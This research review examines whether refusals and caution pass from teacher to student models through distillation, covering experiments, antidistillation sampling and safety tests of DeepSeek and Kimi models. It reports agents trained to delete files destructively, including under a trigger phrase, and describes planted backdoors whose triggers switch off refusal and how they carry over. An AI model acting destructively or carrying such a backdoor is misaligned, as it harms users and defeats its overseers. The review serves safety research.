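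When a task explicitly forbade destruction, the students acted destructively in only 0–3% of trials in nearly every test. The training had mainly changed what they did when they weren't told what to do.

This experiment provides only weak evidence of transfer to another model family. Students built from Qwen2.5-7B chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen. However, the rate in one of the three repetitions was 3.6%, below the original's, and the experiment had no Qwen control to separate the deletion habit from the general effect of short plans.

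### Harm avoidance across model families

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came closer to the experiment missing from the earlier studies by varying the teacher's caution while keeping the questions the same. They made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk human harm to finish a job. Both answered science and knowledge questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. The students trained on those answers then faced scenarios in which an agent had to choose between its goal and people's safety.

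Granite-4.1-8B, a student from a different family, avoided the harmful option in 51.5% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the reckless one. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 58.7% and 31.0%. Under the strict form of the coverage argument, an unrelated teacher should make little difference when all the data are harmless, so this result counts against it. However, teachers made from a Mistral model had weaker effects, and hardly any on Granite.

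Word choice seems to carry part of the signal. The two teachers would have written different next tokens at about 2% of positions in the answers. Leaving those positions out of training removed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Traits may pass between model families more easily through prose than through numbers because words have similar meanings across models.

Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on how often the students refused harmful requests. But their two teachers complied with such requests at nearly equal rates (5.5% and 5.0% on one benchmark), so the experiment cannot show whether a difference in refusal would have passed to the students.

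### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, a paper for ICLR 2026, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six Llama-2 teachers with backdoors that switched off refusal. They distilled each teacher into a clean Llama-2 chat model on harmless instructions, using the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of harmful prompts, but every student stayed below 6%.

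The triggers were words or phrases that rarely occurred in the harmless data, so the teacher's answers contained almost no trace of how it would respond to them. De Muri and colleagues also showed that some backdoors can pass to the student when the trigger consists of words that are individually common in the data. The hidden behaviour then slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text, and the student learns from those shifts.

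Dang and colleagues saw something similar with an agent that deleted files mainly after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit this conditional behaviour, though it was also weaker in the teacher than the unconditional behaviour.

### Whether refusal could travel this way

Some refusal could plausibly transfer between copies of the same model. The theorem supports this, and weakened refusal transferred in both of Konig's pairs. But an ordinary teacher's refusals probably leave a fainter trace than that experiment suggests, because Konig and colleagues altered the teacher's internal activity while it wrote every harmless answer. A normal safety-trained model refuses mainly when it receives a harmful request, so its refusal resembles a backdoor with a rare trigger, which never appears if the collector sends only harmless prompts.

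This route is least likely to work when a third party trains a model from a different family. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply in that case, and a developer copying a closed model cannot make it apply, because it has no access to the teacher's initial weights. The developer also usually has only the teacher's text, not the probabilities that consistently carried preferences between families. The number-list experiments suggest that the effect is typically a few points at most, and CTGT found no sign of DeepSeek's political avoidance in its GPT-OSS student. The main reason to doubt that the route fails here is Tang and Yen's results, which suggest that a teacher's general caution can pass between families through prose, even if a specific habit of refusing does not.

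A direct test would start with a base model that has had no safety training. Researchers would make two teachers from it, one with refusal training and one with the same amount of training on harmless tasks. Both would answer the same harmless prompts, and the researchers would remove every refusal, warning and safety remark. If they dropped one teacher's answer to a prompt, they would drop the other's too, so that the choice of prompts could not carry a signal. They would then train students on the remaining text alone, some from the same base model and some from another family, repeating each run several times. If refusal can pass through unrelated data, students of the refusal-trained teacher should comply with fewer harmful requests than students of the other teacher.

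The test would need many prompts. With 100 harmful requests, the margin of error on a compliance rate near 50% is about 10 points, so the test could easily miss an effect of the size Tang and colleagues found between families. With 1,500 requests, the margin is about 2.5 points.

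## Experiments that try to make safeguards carry over

A developer who wants a student to refuse harmful requests can send the teacher harmful prompts and train the student on the refusals, rather than rely on hidden signals in unrelated data. Theory predicts that this should work, and that a few refusals should be enough if the starting model has already had safety training. Experimental results are mixed. In one experiment, training on 28,000 answers from a cautious teacher made the students less safe, while in another, ten examples passed on most of a narrow habit.

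### Refusals from o1-mini

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make small open-weight models safer in languages other than English. Most safety training uses English, so people can sometimes get a harmful answer by translating the request. The researchers sent 28,190 prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI, and trained three chat models on its answers with LoRA.

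They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. Six of these, including Swahili and Javanese, did not appear in the training data. GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, the last meaning incoherent or off the subject. The table gives the share of unsafe answers. Its last column comes from a repeat of the training that used only o1-mini's plain refusals:

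| Model | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma's rate of unsafe answers quadrupled, whereas a perfect copy of o1-mini would have given unsafe answers about 3% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, so chance doesn't explain either rise, but it could easily explain Llama's small one. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Fine-tuning all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA made little difference (19.8%).

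### Why the students got worse

Zhang and colleagues suggest three causes, which may add to one another. Many of o1-mini's answers were not simple refusals. The students may also have magnified the teacher's occasional failures. Finally, the training may have made the students forget some of what they knew, including their earlier safety training.

The evidence is best for the first of these. The researchers had another model classify o1-mini's answers, and it labelled 57% as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases. In these, o1-mini engaged with a sensitive prompt without giving harmful content, such as by discussing a controversial piece of history or carefully handling an unsafe role-play. When the researchers trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma lost much less safety.

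This makes sense because the student imitates training data that, in boundary cases, pair a dangerous-sounding prompt with an answer that starts helpfully. o1-mini could judge where to stop, but a student with 2 billion weights may well learn the helpful start without the judgement. The result therefore weakens the coverage argument less than it seems to, because about a third of the supposed refusals were examples of engaging with the request.

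This can't be the full explanation, though. Even with plain refusals only, Gemma gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as before training. Dropping the other answers also shrank the data set by more than 40%, and the study does not separate the effect of less data from that of cleaner data.

There is also some evidence of forgetting. All three students got worse at school mathematics, by 5 to 8 points, and training on plain refusals did not fix this. The idea that students magnify the teacher's failures has the least support, because the researchers never varied how often the teacher failed.

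Part of Qwen's rise came from its improved Swahili. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. After training, it wrote coherent Swahili somewhat more often, and some of the newly coherent answers were harmful. Something similar may have happened in the medical study, where a starting model that rambled learned to answer questions directly.

The experiment included no students trained on human-written refusals, so it can't show that distillation teaches refusal less effectively than ordinary fine-tuning. It shows only that a cautious teacher's answers are not automatically good safety data.

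### Distilling the reasoning behind a refusal

A small student that can't pick up the teacher's judgement from its answers might still learn it from the teacher's reasoning, which is the idea behind deliberative alignment. The developer gives a reasoning model a harmful prompt and the relevant part of a written safety policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then answers. A classifier removes bad examples, and the developer trains the student on the prompt, reasoning and answer, without the policy text. The student should then apply the policy without being shown it.

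*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, April 2026) tried this with seven teachers and six students, which ranged from half a billion to 14 billion weights. It clearly helped against an automated attack in which another model keeps rewording a harmful request for up to eight rounds. The attack succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B 68% of the time, and against the distilled version 18% of the time. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the rate fell from 88% to 68%.

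But a safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, yet some were worse than smaller ones at making a given student safe. The gap remained after a further round of reinforcement learning. Teacher size mattered more for the student's general ability. When a teacher with 1.5 billion weights taught the student with 14 billion, the student's scores on general tests fell by about half.

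The students' failures were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, and for many of the prompts where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The student's probabilities and internal activity were also closer to its starting model's on unsafe answers than on safe ones. They conclude that the unsafe answers come from the starting model's behaviour, which the student retains beneath the new reasoning.

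One would expect this if the starting model can influence the result again at each step of distillation, but the evidence is only a correlation. The safe answers contain a style of reasoning that the starting model never used, so they would resemble its outputs less whatever caused the unsafe ones.

The researchers could still use the correlation to choose safer answers. They had the student write eight answers and kept the one least like its starting model, which cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three sets of test prompts. This method required generating eight times as much text and lowered general test scores by 8% to 11%.

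One weakness of the study is that the same classifier, a version of Llama Guard, selected the training examples and scored the finished students. A student could have learned to score well with this classifier in ways that would not raise its score with a different judge.

### A teacher that refuses everything

Adding refusals to the training data can also make a student refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) passed refusal on to a student while largely avoiding this problem, even though their teacher refused almost everything.

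The teacher was the student's starting model, except that the researchers added the refusal direction to its internal activity at every token. The altered model refused 95% to 100% of 805 harmless requests. For example, it declined to explain who Larry Page is and called it unsafe to clean a showerhead.

Training used only 100 harmful prompts. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities served as the target. *SafeSteer* did not compare the two models over the whole vocabulary. It used a set *S* of just 50 tokens that the added direction makes much more likely, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". At each position in the answer, the loss is

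$$L = \sum_{v \in S} q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

where *q* is the student's probability for token *v* and *p* is the teacher's. A full Kullback–Leibler divergence is smallest when *q* equals *p*. This sum leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, and each of its terms is smallest when *q* is *p* divided by *e*, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. So the loss raises the refusal words without pushing them all the way to the teacher's extreme level.

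The table gives the average harmful-compliance rate over seven tests and the share of the 805 harmless requests that each model refused:

| Student | Harmful compliance, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.6% | 1.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 1.6% → 1.2% |

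(The paper reports 1.48% for the trained Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's seven test results average 1.6%.) Average scores for general ability changed by less than a point in every model.

Safety improved noticeably in the Qwen models but only slightly in the Llama ones. The Qwen models also refused 11 to 14 more of the 805 harmless requests than before. That increase is small, but unnecessary refusals rose most where safety improved most. A phrase search counted these refusals, so some may be answers that used a word like "illegal".

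The coverage argument explains most of the pattern. The teacher also refused harmless requests, but the training prompts included none, so the student was not directly trained to do the same. The refusals it was trained on were all responses to harmful requests, which it could already recognise.

The method can fail badly if the 50 tokens are poorly chosen. When Li and colleagues used the unaltered Llama-3-8B to choose them, they were mostly paragraph breaks. Training on those tokens raised the model's compliance on one test from 1% to 75%.

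*SafeSteer* also has requirements that most distillers don't meet. Its teacher is an exaggerated version of the student, so the developer must have the model's weights, and the model must already be able to refuse. The method can strengthen an existing safeguard but can't transfer one from a closed model.

### Ten examples of political avoidance

The clearest measurement of how many refusals it takes to pass on the habit through text alone comes from political censorship, where the starting model's own safety training is less likely to confuse the results. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects that DeepSeek's R1 would not answer properly, although three other models did not treat them as harmful. R1 rarely refused outright. In 97% of cases it gave a stock statement of the Chinese government's position, and it skipped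 the written reasoning that normally precedes its answers.

DeepSeek had released six smaller models distilled from R1, built on Qwen and Llama and trained on about 800,000 samples. These six avoided between 0.15% and 0.30% of the questions, or about 15 to 30 out of 10,030. R1 avoided all of them, because the researchers had kept only questions it avoided. But R1 also avoided more than 90% of a fresh set of questions in most categories, so the drop is real. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have ended up in DeepSeek's training data, because most of the questions the six models still avoided concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

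They then deliberately added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a collection of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. With 10 Taiwan examples, the student avoided 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it avoided 95.5%. When the researchers replaced the stock statements in the 10 examples with one fixed refusal sentence, the student avoided 98.5%. Its scores in mathematics and science changed little.

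This covers a case that CTGT's finance experiment did not test. The training data in that experiment contained no politics, and the student did not pick up the teacher's avoidance. The student does pick up the teacher's habit when the data contain examples of it, even if those examples make up only 1% of the total.

The habit also spread to other sensitive Chinese subjects, on which the student models became more evasive, and to ordinary science questions, which they more often answered without first writing out their reasoning. Skipping the reasoning has no obvious use in a biology question, so it is the kind of functionless similarity that Graebner counted as evidence of a common source.

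Consistency is the most likely reason that 10 examples had such a large effect here, while 28,000 of o1-mini's answers did harm. R1's stock answers closely resemble one another, and the fixed refusal sentence worked best, whereas o1-mini's answers were inconsistent. Recognising a question about Taiwan is also much easier than recognising harm across 18 categories and ten languages. And because Qwen is a Chinese model, it may have been easier to train to give such answers than an American model.

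### Removing knowledge before distillation

All of these methods teach a student to refuse, and anyone with its weights can train the refusals away. A developer might prefer a student that lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether. Unlearning algorithms are meant to remove such knowledge, but they mostly suppress it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling the unlearned model into a student makes the knowledge much harder to restore, as long as the student starts from random weights.

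Their first experiment separates what a model does from what it could easily be made to do. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. To remove the bilingual model's Korean, they trained it to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages until the two models were almost indistinguishable. They did the same with a network whose weights were random.

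The two students behaved almost identically, and neither could handle Korean. When the researchers trained both on Korean, the student that had once been able to handle it recovered the ability quickly. The student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened when the forbidden skill was multiplication and division.

In practice, no developer has a teacher model completely free of the unwanted knowledge, so Lee and colleagues made approximate ones with three existing unlearning algorithms. With each algorithm, a new student trained from scratch on the teacher's probabilities was much harder to retrain on the removed material than the teacher itself. In some cases the student resisted retraining about as well as a model that had never seen the material. The quality of the unlearning mattered, and the weakest result came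 from a teacher that had lost much of its ability to add and subtract along with its ability to multiply.

Little of the suppressed knowledge seems to have leaked to the student, though it could have. The student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, and Tang and colleagues later found that preferences can pass between different models in that way.

Training from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old model instead of replacing it:

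$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ is the weights, *N* is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1, the student starts as a fresh random network. Distillation then repairs the damage, but only for the abilities that the teacher still shows. More damage gave more protection but required more computing. At the strongest setting, the student was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the computing.

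The results were less decisive in a test closer to real dangers, in which Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge of biological and cyber weapons. The knowledge came back more slowly than it did after unlearning alone, but general knowledge scores fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was first trained on. They may be right, but the best results are still limited to toy problems with models of about 100 million weights.

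This protection hardly exists when a third party copies a closed model, because the copier normally starts from a pre-trained model that may already know the dangerous subject. Even if the student learns to imitate the teacher's ignorance perfectly, that knowledge may still be easy to recover, as Korean was in the bilingual model. Companies that distil their own models could use the method, especially if they plan to release the small version's weights.

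### Outputs that teach less

When a copier doesn't want the safeguard, the provider controls only the text it sends out. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed altering that text so that it still answers the user's question but makes poor training data. US agencies have since advised AI companies to alter responses as one defence against copying.

The provider does not know what student the copier will use, so it keeps a small model of its own as a stand-in. It also makes a second copy of the stand-in and nudges its weights in the direction that makes it worse at some skill, such as mathematics. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original stand-in does, then training on that token should push a student in the same bad direction. Call this difference Δ(*v*) for token *v*. When the teacher writes, it chooses each token with a probability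 proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where *p* is the teacher's usual probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets how strongly the provider interferes.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher is choosing between two words, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the added term favours the second word by 0.8, the first word's probability drops to about 0.4. If the first word's probability had been 0.99, the same term would have lowered it only to about 0.98. A modest added term therefore mostly changes words for which the teacher gave the alternatives similar probabilities, which is why its answers can stay correct.

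Savani and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with a stand-in from the Qwen family and a Llama student. They could make the student worse than it had been before distillation while the teacher still got 70% of its answers right. Raising the temperature did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The method worked even though the stand-in and the student came from different families, which matters because a provider would have to guess which model the student is.

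Seventy per cent accuracy is still a large loss, and the figure understates the damage to the teacher's answers. In one sample from a teacher with about that accuracy, the answer to a simple problem about a painter's earnings begins by repeating the word "fiber" several times and claiming that the model cannot help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. A benchmark that checks only the final number would count this answer as a success, even though a paying customer would not.

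Later papers have tried to limit how much these defences degrade the teacher's output. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes altering only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that the rest stays coherent and the change is hard to detect. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has produced it, and reports that a student's accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such defences by how fluent and usable the text remains, as well as by the teacher's accuracy.

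A more serious problem is that the damage may not last. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier tests measured the student immediately after distillation, but a serious competitor would keep training it. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student was worse after distillation, but further reinforcement learning removed almost all of the difference, and the student still ended up better than one that had never been distilled. At the highest strength, the damage lasted, but the teacher performed so badly that its outputs were hardly worth copying.

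Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any company would accept even the 10% loss. Their experiments used only very small models and mathematics, so the defence could work better elsewhere. But the general difficulty would remain, because a mathematician who wants a proof and a copier who wants training data send the same request, and any proof that helps the mathematician also helps the copier. The researchers are more favourable to blocking a whole dangerous domain, as Anthropic does with some cyber requests to Claude Fable 5, because there the added security can justify the inconvenience.

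Even if antidistillation worked perfectly, it would protect people by keeping the ability from spreading, and the student would not inherit any refusals. In principle, a provider could instead use it to pass on a safeguard, because Δ can be built from any measurable behaviour of the stand-in. The provider could choose words, even in answers about cooking, that nudge a student towards refusing harmful requests. Savani and colleagues did not test this, and further training might well remove the safeguard.

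### Which safeguards need the developer's cooperation

These measures differ most in what they ask of the person who trains the student:

| Measure | What the student's developer has to do | How an unwilling developer avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's refusals | Send harmful prompts and keep clear refusals | Deletes the refusals or never asks |
| Safety reasoning | Write a policy and have the teacher apply it | Leaves this step out |
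| *SafeSteer* | Alter a model it holds and train on the result | Leaves this step out |
| Unlearning before distillation | Train from scratch, or nearly so | Starts from a pre-trained model |
| Antidistillation sampling | Nothing | Trains the student further |

Antidistillation sampling is the only one of these methods that works without the developer's help, and the only one that makes the product worse for everyone else. Its one advantage over closing accounts is that the alteration stays in the text, even in stored answers that someone else trains on later.

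Many developers want the teacher's skill and don't think about its refusals at all, so whether the refusals carry over depends on how they clean their data. The Taiwan experiment suggests that a careless developer's model could learn a narrow refusal habit from a handful of examples the developer never noticed. But Naseh and colleagues added their examples to only 1,000 others, and ten might have no effect among 800,000. A developer that keeps only answers with a checkable result, as is natural for mathematics or programming, would also discard refusals without meaning to.

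The safeguards also depend on cooperation after the student is finished, because users of released weights can remove its refusals. Of these measures, only unlearning before distillation is designed for that situation, but in Lee and colleagues' tests, even models that had never learned the subject could learn it from new data.

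## Safety tests of released models trained on other models' outputs

Researchers built most of the students described so far only for research. Companies have also released models trained, or allegedly trained, on another model's outputs, and outsiders can test these for safety. The results are harder to interpret than experimental results because the company chose the training data and usually keeps it private.

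### Six models distilled from DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. Two months later, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2025) reported safety tests of all six from before and after distillation. The result is early, and the models are now old. DeepSeek was also distilling its own teacher model, so it could add its own fine-tuning data.

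The researchers, who work for the telecoms company China Unicom, used a Chinese-language test based on a government standard. One part consists of risky questions about discrimination and "violation of values", a category that includes promoting violence and pornography. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 463 questions. The table gives the shares of questions that each model refused, answered responsibly (with some positive guidance) and answered harmfully. R1's own scores come from the team's previous paper, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

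| Model (billions of weights) | Refused, before → after | Responsible, before → after | Harmful, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Math (1.5) | 59.0% → 59.0% | 49.2% → 47.1% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen Math (7) | 64.2% → 60.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama (8) | 60.7% → 59.4% | 44.7% → 50.8% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen (14) | 63.9% → 59.4% | 63.7% → 50.5% | 0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen (32) | 63.7% → 62.9% | 63.3% → 52.7% | 0% → 0.9% |
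| Llama (70) | 52.5% → 55.1% | 50.3% → 53.8% | 6.9% → 3.5% |
| Average of the six | 60.7% → 59.4% | 55.6% → 50.7% | 5.6% → 3.1% |
| R1 (teacher) | 67.6% | 67.2% | 0% |

On average, refusals hardly changed, while responsible and harmful answers both became less common. Converted back into counts, the results are 155 harmful answers across the six models before distillation and 87 after. The two small mathematics models account for 59 of the 68 fewer harmful answers, while the two larger Qwen models rose from none to six and four. A perfect copy of R1 would have refused more often than any of the models in the "before" column and given no harmful answers.

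The larger Llama model improved on all three measures. The smaller one gave more responsible answers and slightly fewer harmful ones, but refused slightly less often. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's data, much of it in Chinese, helped these models understand the questions because Llama had seen little Chinese in pre-training. Results from a separate multiple-choice test on recognising risky content fit this explanation for the smaller Llama, which gained 7 points, but not for the larger one, which lost 5.

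### What the six models really started from

The "before" column has a serious flaw. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, lists the model from which the company built each student, and five of the six were base models, without the usual safety training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues instead tested the "Instruct" versions, which Meta or Qwen's developer had post-trained. The list is somewhat unclear about the smaller Llama, but DeepSeek's model card names "Llama3.1-8B-Base". Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama started from an Instruct model, so it is the only true before-and-after pair.

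The other five students started from base models, yet they refused about 60% of the risky questions, nearly as many as models with full safety training. They therefore probably learned much of this behaviour from DeepSeek's data. The study did not test the base models themselves, so the size of the gain is unknown.

The students' shares of responsible answers also moved closer together, from a range of 45% to 64% before distillation to a range of 47% to 54% afterwards. Models from two companies would be expected to converge like this if they had learned how to respond from the same 800,000 samples.

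Those samples didn't all come from R1. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly mathematics and programming, which DeepSeek generated with an earlier version of R1 and kept only if the answer was correct. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, role-play and similar tasks, and some came from the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek does not report how many samples were refusals, but any refusals were probably in this second group.

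The students' scores fit that account. On average they refused 24% of the discrimination questions and 85% of those about values. V3 refused 24% and 86%, and R1 refused 32% and 94%. The students' refusal rates were therefore closer to V3's than to those of R1, their nominal teacher. The match could be a coincidence, because individual students varied by several points either way. If it isn't, refusals carried over to these released models because the developer included the right examples, as the coverage argument predicts.

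DeepSeek's output filter did not carry over to the distilled models. On DeepSeek's own service, a program checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3, which judges whether to withdraw the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's average safety score on six tests was 95.0 with this system and 85.9 without it. On HarmBench, R1 scored 89.3 with the system and 35.0 without it, though the paper attributes the weakness to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

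### The one true pair, tested in English

The 70-billion Llama got safer in Chinese, but it got less safe in English. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, gave it and its real starting model four sets of harmful tasks, with GPT-4o judging most of the answers. These are the shares of tasks on which each model behaved safely:

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | R1 (teacher) |
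|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies (5,694) | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks (377) | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Harmful code execution (500) | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations (200) | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |

R1's own behaviour can explain some of this decline. A perfect copy of R1 would have lost about 21 points on the code test, and the student lost 27. But on the policy test, a perfect copy would have lost barely a point, and the student lost 7. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakened Llama's earlier safety training, which would explain why the student is less safe than both its teacher and its starting model.

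The student's unsafe answers also became more useful to an attacker. In the phishing test, a grading model scored the student's skill at manipulating the victim at 1.96 out of 5, up from 1.61 before distillation. On harmful questions that the student and the original Llama both answered unsafely, two other scoring models rated the student's answers as more helpful. A harmful-compliance rate does not capture this change because it counts vague and detailed harmful answers the same.

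The difference between Chinese and English may come from Llama's weak Chinese, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest, but the two studies also covered different subjects. The Chinese questions were largely about discrimination and values, while three of the four English tests involved hacking or fraud. On the policy test, the student was 11 points safer than the original Llama on hate and toxicity but more than 20 points worse on security risks. The student may therefore look safer in Chinese partly because of the subjects the Chinese test covers.

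### Kimi K3's hacking ability

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. A US science adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude's outputs, so it is much closer to the case that worries American officials.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability that month, and CAISI (2026) published the results. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks, scored 24.4%. The US models gained full control of the engine in an average of 20 cases, and K3 never did. In a simulated company network with no active defenders, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32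 attack steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

These figures measure the models' ability. The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which a customer asking for an attack would normally encounter, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The 44-point gap therefore doesn't show whether K3 is more or less likely to refuse than the US models. On refusals, the institutes report only that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits or the network attack.

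The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a data set built from Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little about attacks. K3 could then have come close to Claude in general ability without picking up its hacking skill. If so, Anthropic's filters would have protected people by limiting the hacking skill K3 learned, even though K3 did not learn to refuse.

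The evidence for this idea is thin. The Decoder says the institutes' results support it because they reveal abilities in US models that the public can't normally reach. That shows only that Claude's hacking skill was hard to copy, not that Moonshot copied everything else. K3 may simply be weaker at long, difficult tasks. In CAISI's tests, an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, trailed leading US models on software engineering as well as hacking, even though providers don't block answers about ordinary software engineering. A better test would compare K3's gap on hacking with its gap on equally difficult programming tasks that no filter blocks.

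### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company kept the model's general coding skills and wanted to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

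Removing this data is an attempt to use missing knowledge as a safeguard, though it may leave much of that knowledge in place. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training. If Moonshot removed the data only from that later stage, K3.1 Pro received less additional training in this area but kept K3's existing knowledge, including enough to finish the simulated network attack once in ten tries. General coding skill is also useful to a hacker, and Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one test of difficult programming tasks, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

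A study for the research organisation FAR.AI, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), found that the model refused nearly all direct harmful requests but that its refusals were easy to bypass.

Moonshot itself decided to leave out cyber data, a decision that could not have come from a teacher model's answers. The company announced it about a week after China proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware and finding software flaws. Moonshot may also have taken the general idea from American companies that limit their models' hacking skills, which would be closer to Kroeber's stimulus diffusion than to distillation.

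### Where a refusal came from

The source of K3.1 Pro's refusals is much less clear. The model could have learned to refuse from a teacher model's outputs, it could have already refused before any distillation, or Moonshot could have separately trained it to refuse. An outside tester would see the same behavior in all three cases.

Later safety training can make it look as if a student inherited its teacher's caution. After testing DeepSeek's six students, Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 50,000 of their own safety and reasoning examples. The students' average refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, very close to R1's 67.6%. Someone who tested only R1 and the fine-tuned students might conclude that distillation had preserved almost all of R1's caution, when 7.5 points came from a telecoms company's fine-tuning.

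A model can inherit behaviour from another model that its developer never chose as a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages used in pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add them on purpose. A base model could therefore pick up some of a chatbot's refusals from the web before anyone sets out to distil the chatbot.

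Separating these sources takes several versions of the same model, each tested on the same harmful requests:

| Compare the newly distilled student with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Its starting model | The total effect of distillation |
| The same starting model trained on someone else's answers to the same prompts | What was particular to this teacher |
| The same starting model trained on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts only | How many refusals depended on the teacher's answers to sensitive prompts |
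| The finished model, after the developer's own safety training | What the developer added |

The third comparison can show that the teacher's answers affected the student's refusals even when the refusal rate has not changed. Suppose the starting model and the distilled student each refuse 60 of 100 harmful requests, but another copy, trained without the sensitive prompts, refuses only 25. Fine-tuning alone would then have removed more than half of the original refusals, and the teacher's answers made up the loss. The sensitive prompts must be left out entirely, because deleting only the refusals would itself push the copy towards compliance.

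Most of these comparisons require intermediate versions and data that only the developer has. Outsiders can make the first comparison if the developer names a public starting model, as DeepSeek did. For Kimi, they could give K3 and K3.1 Pro the same requests to see how much caution the later training added, but this would not show whether that training used another company's outputs.

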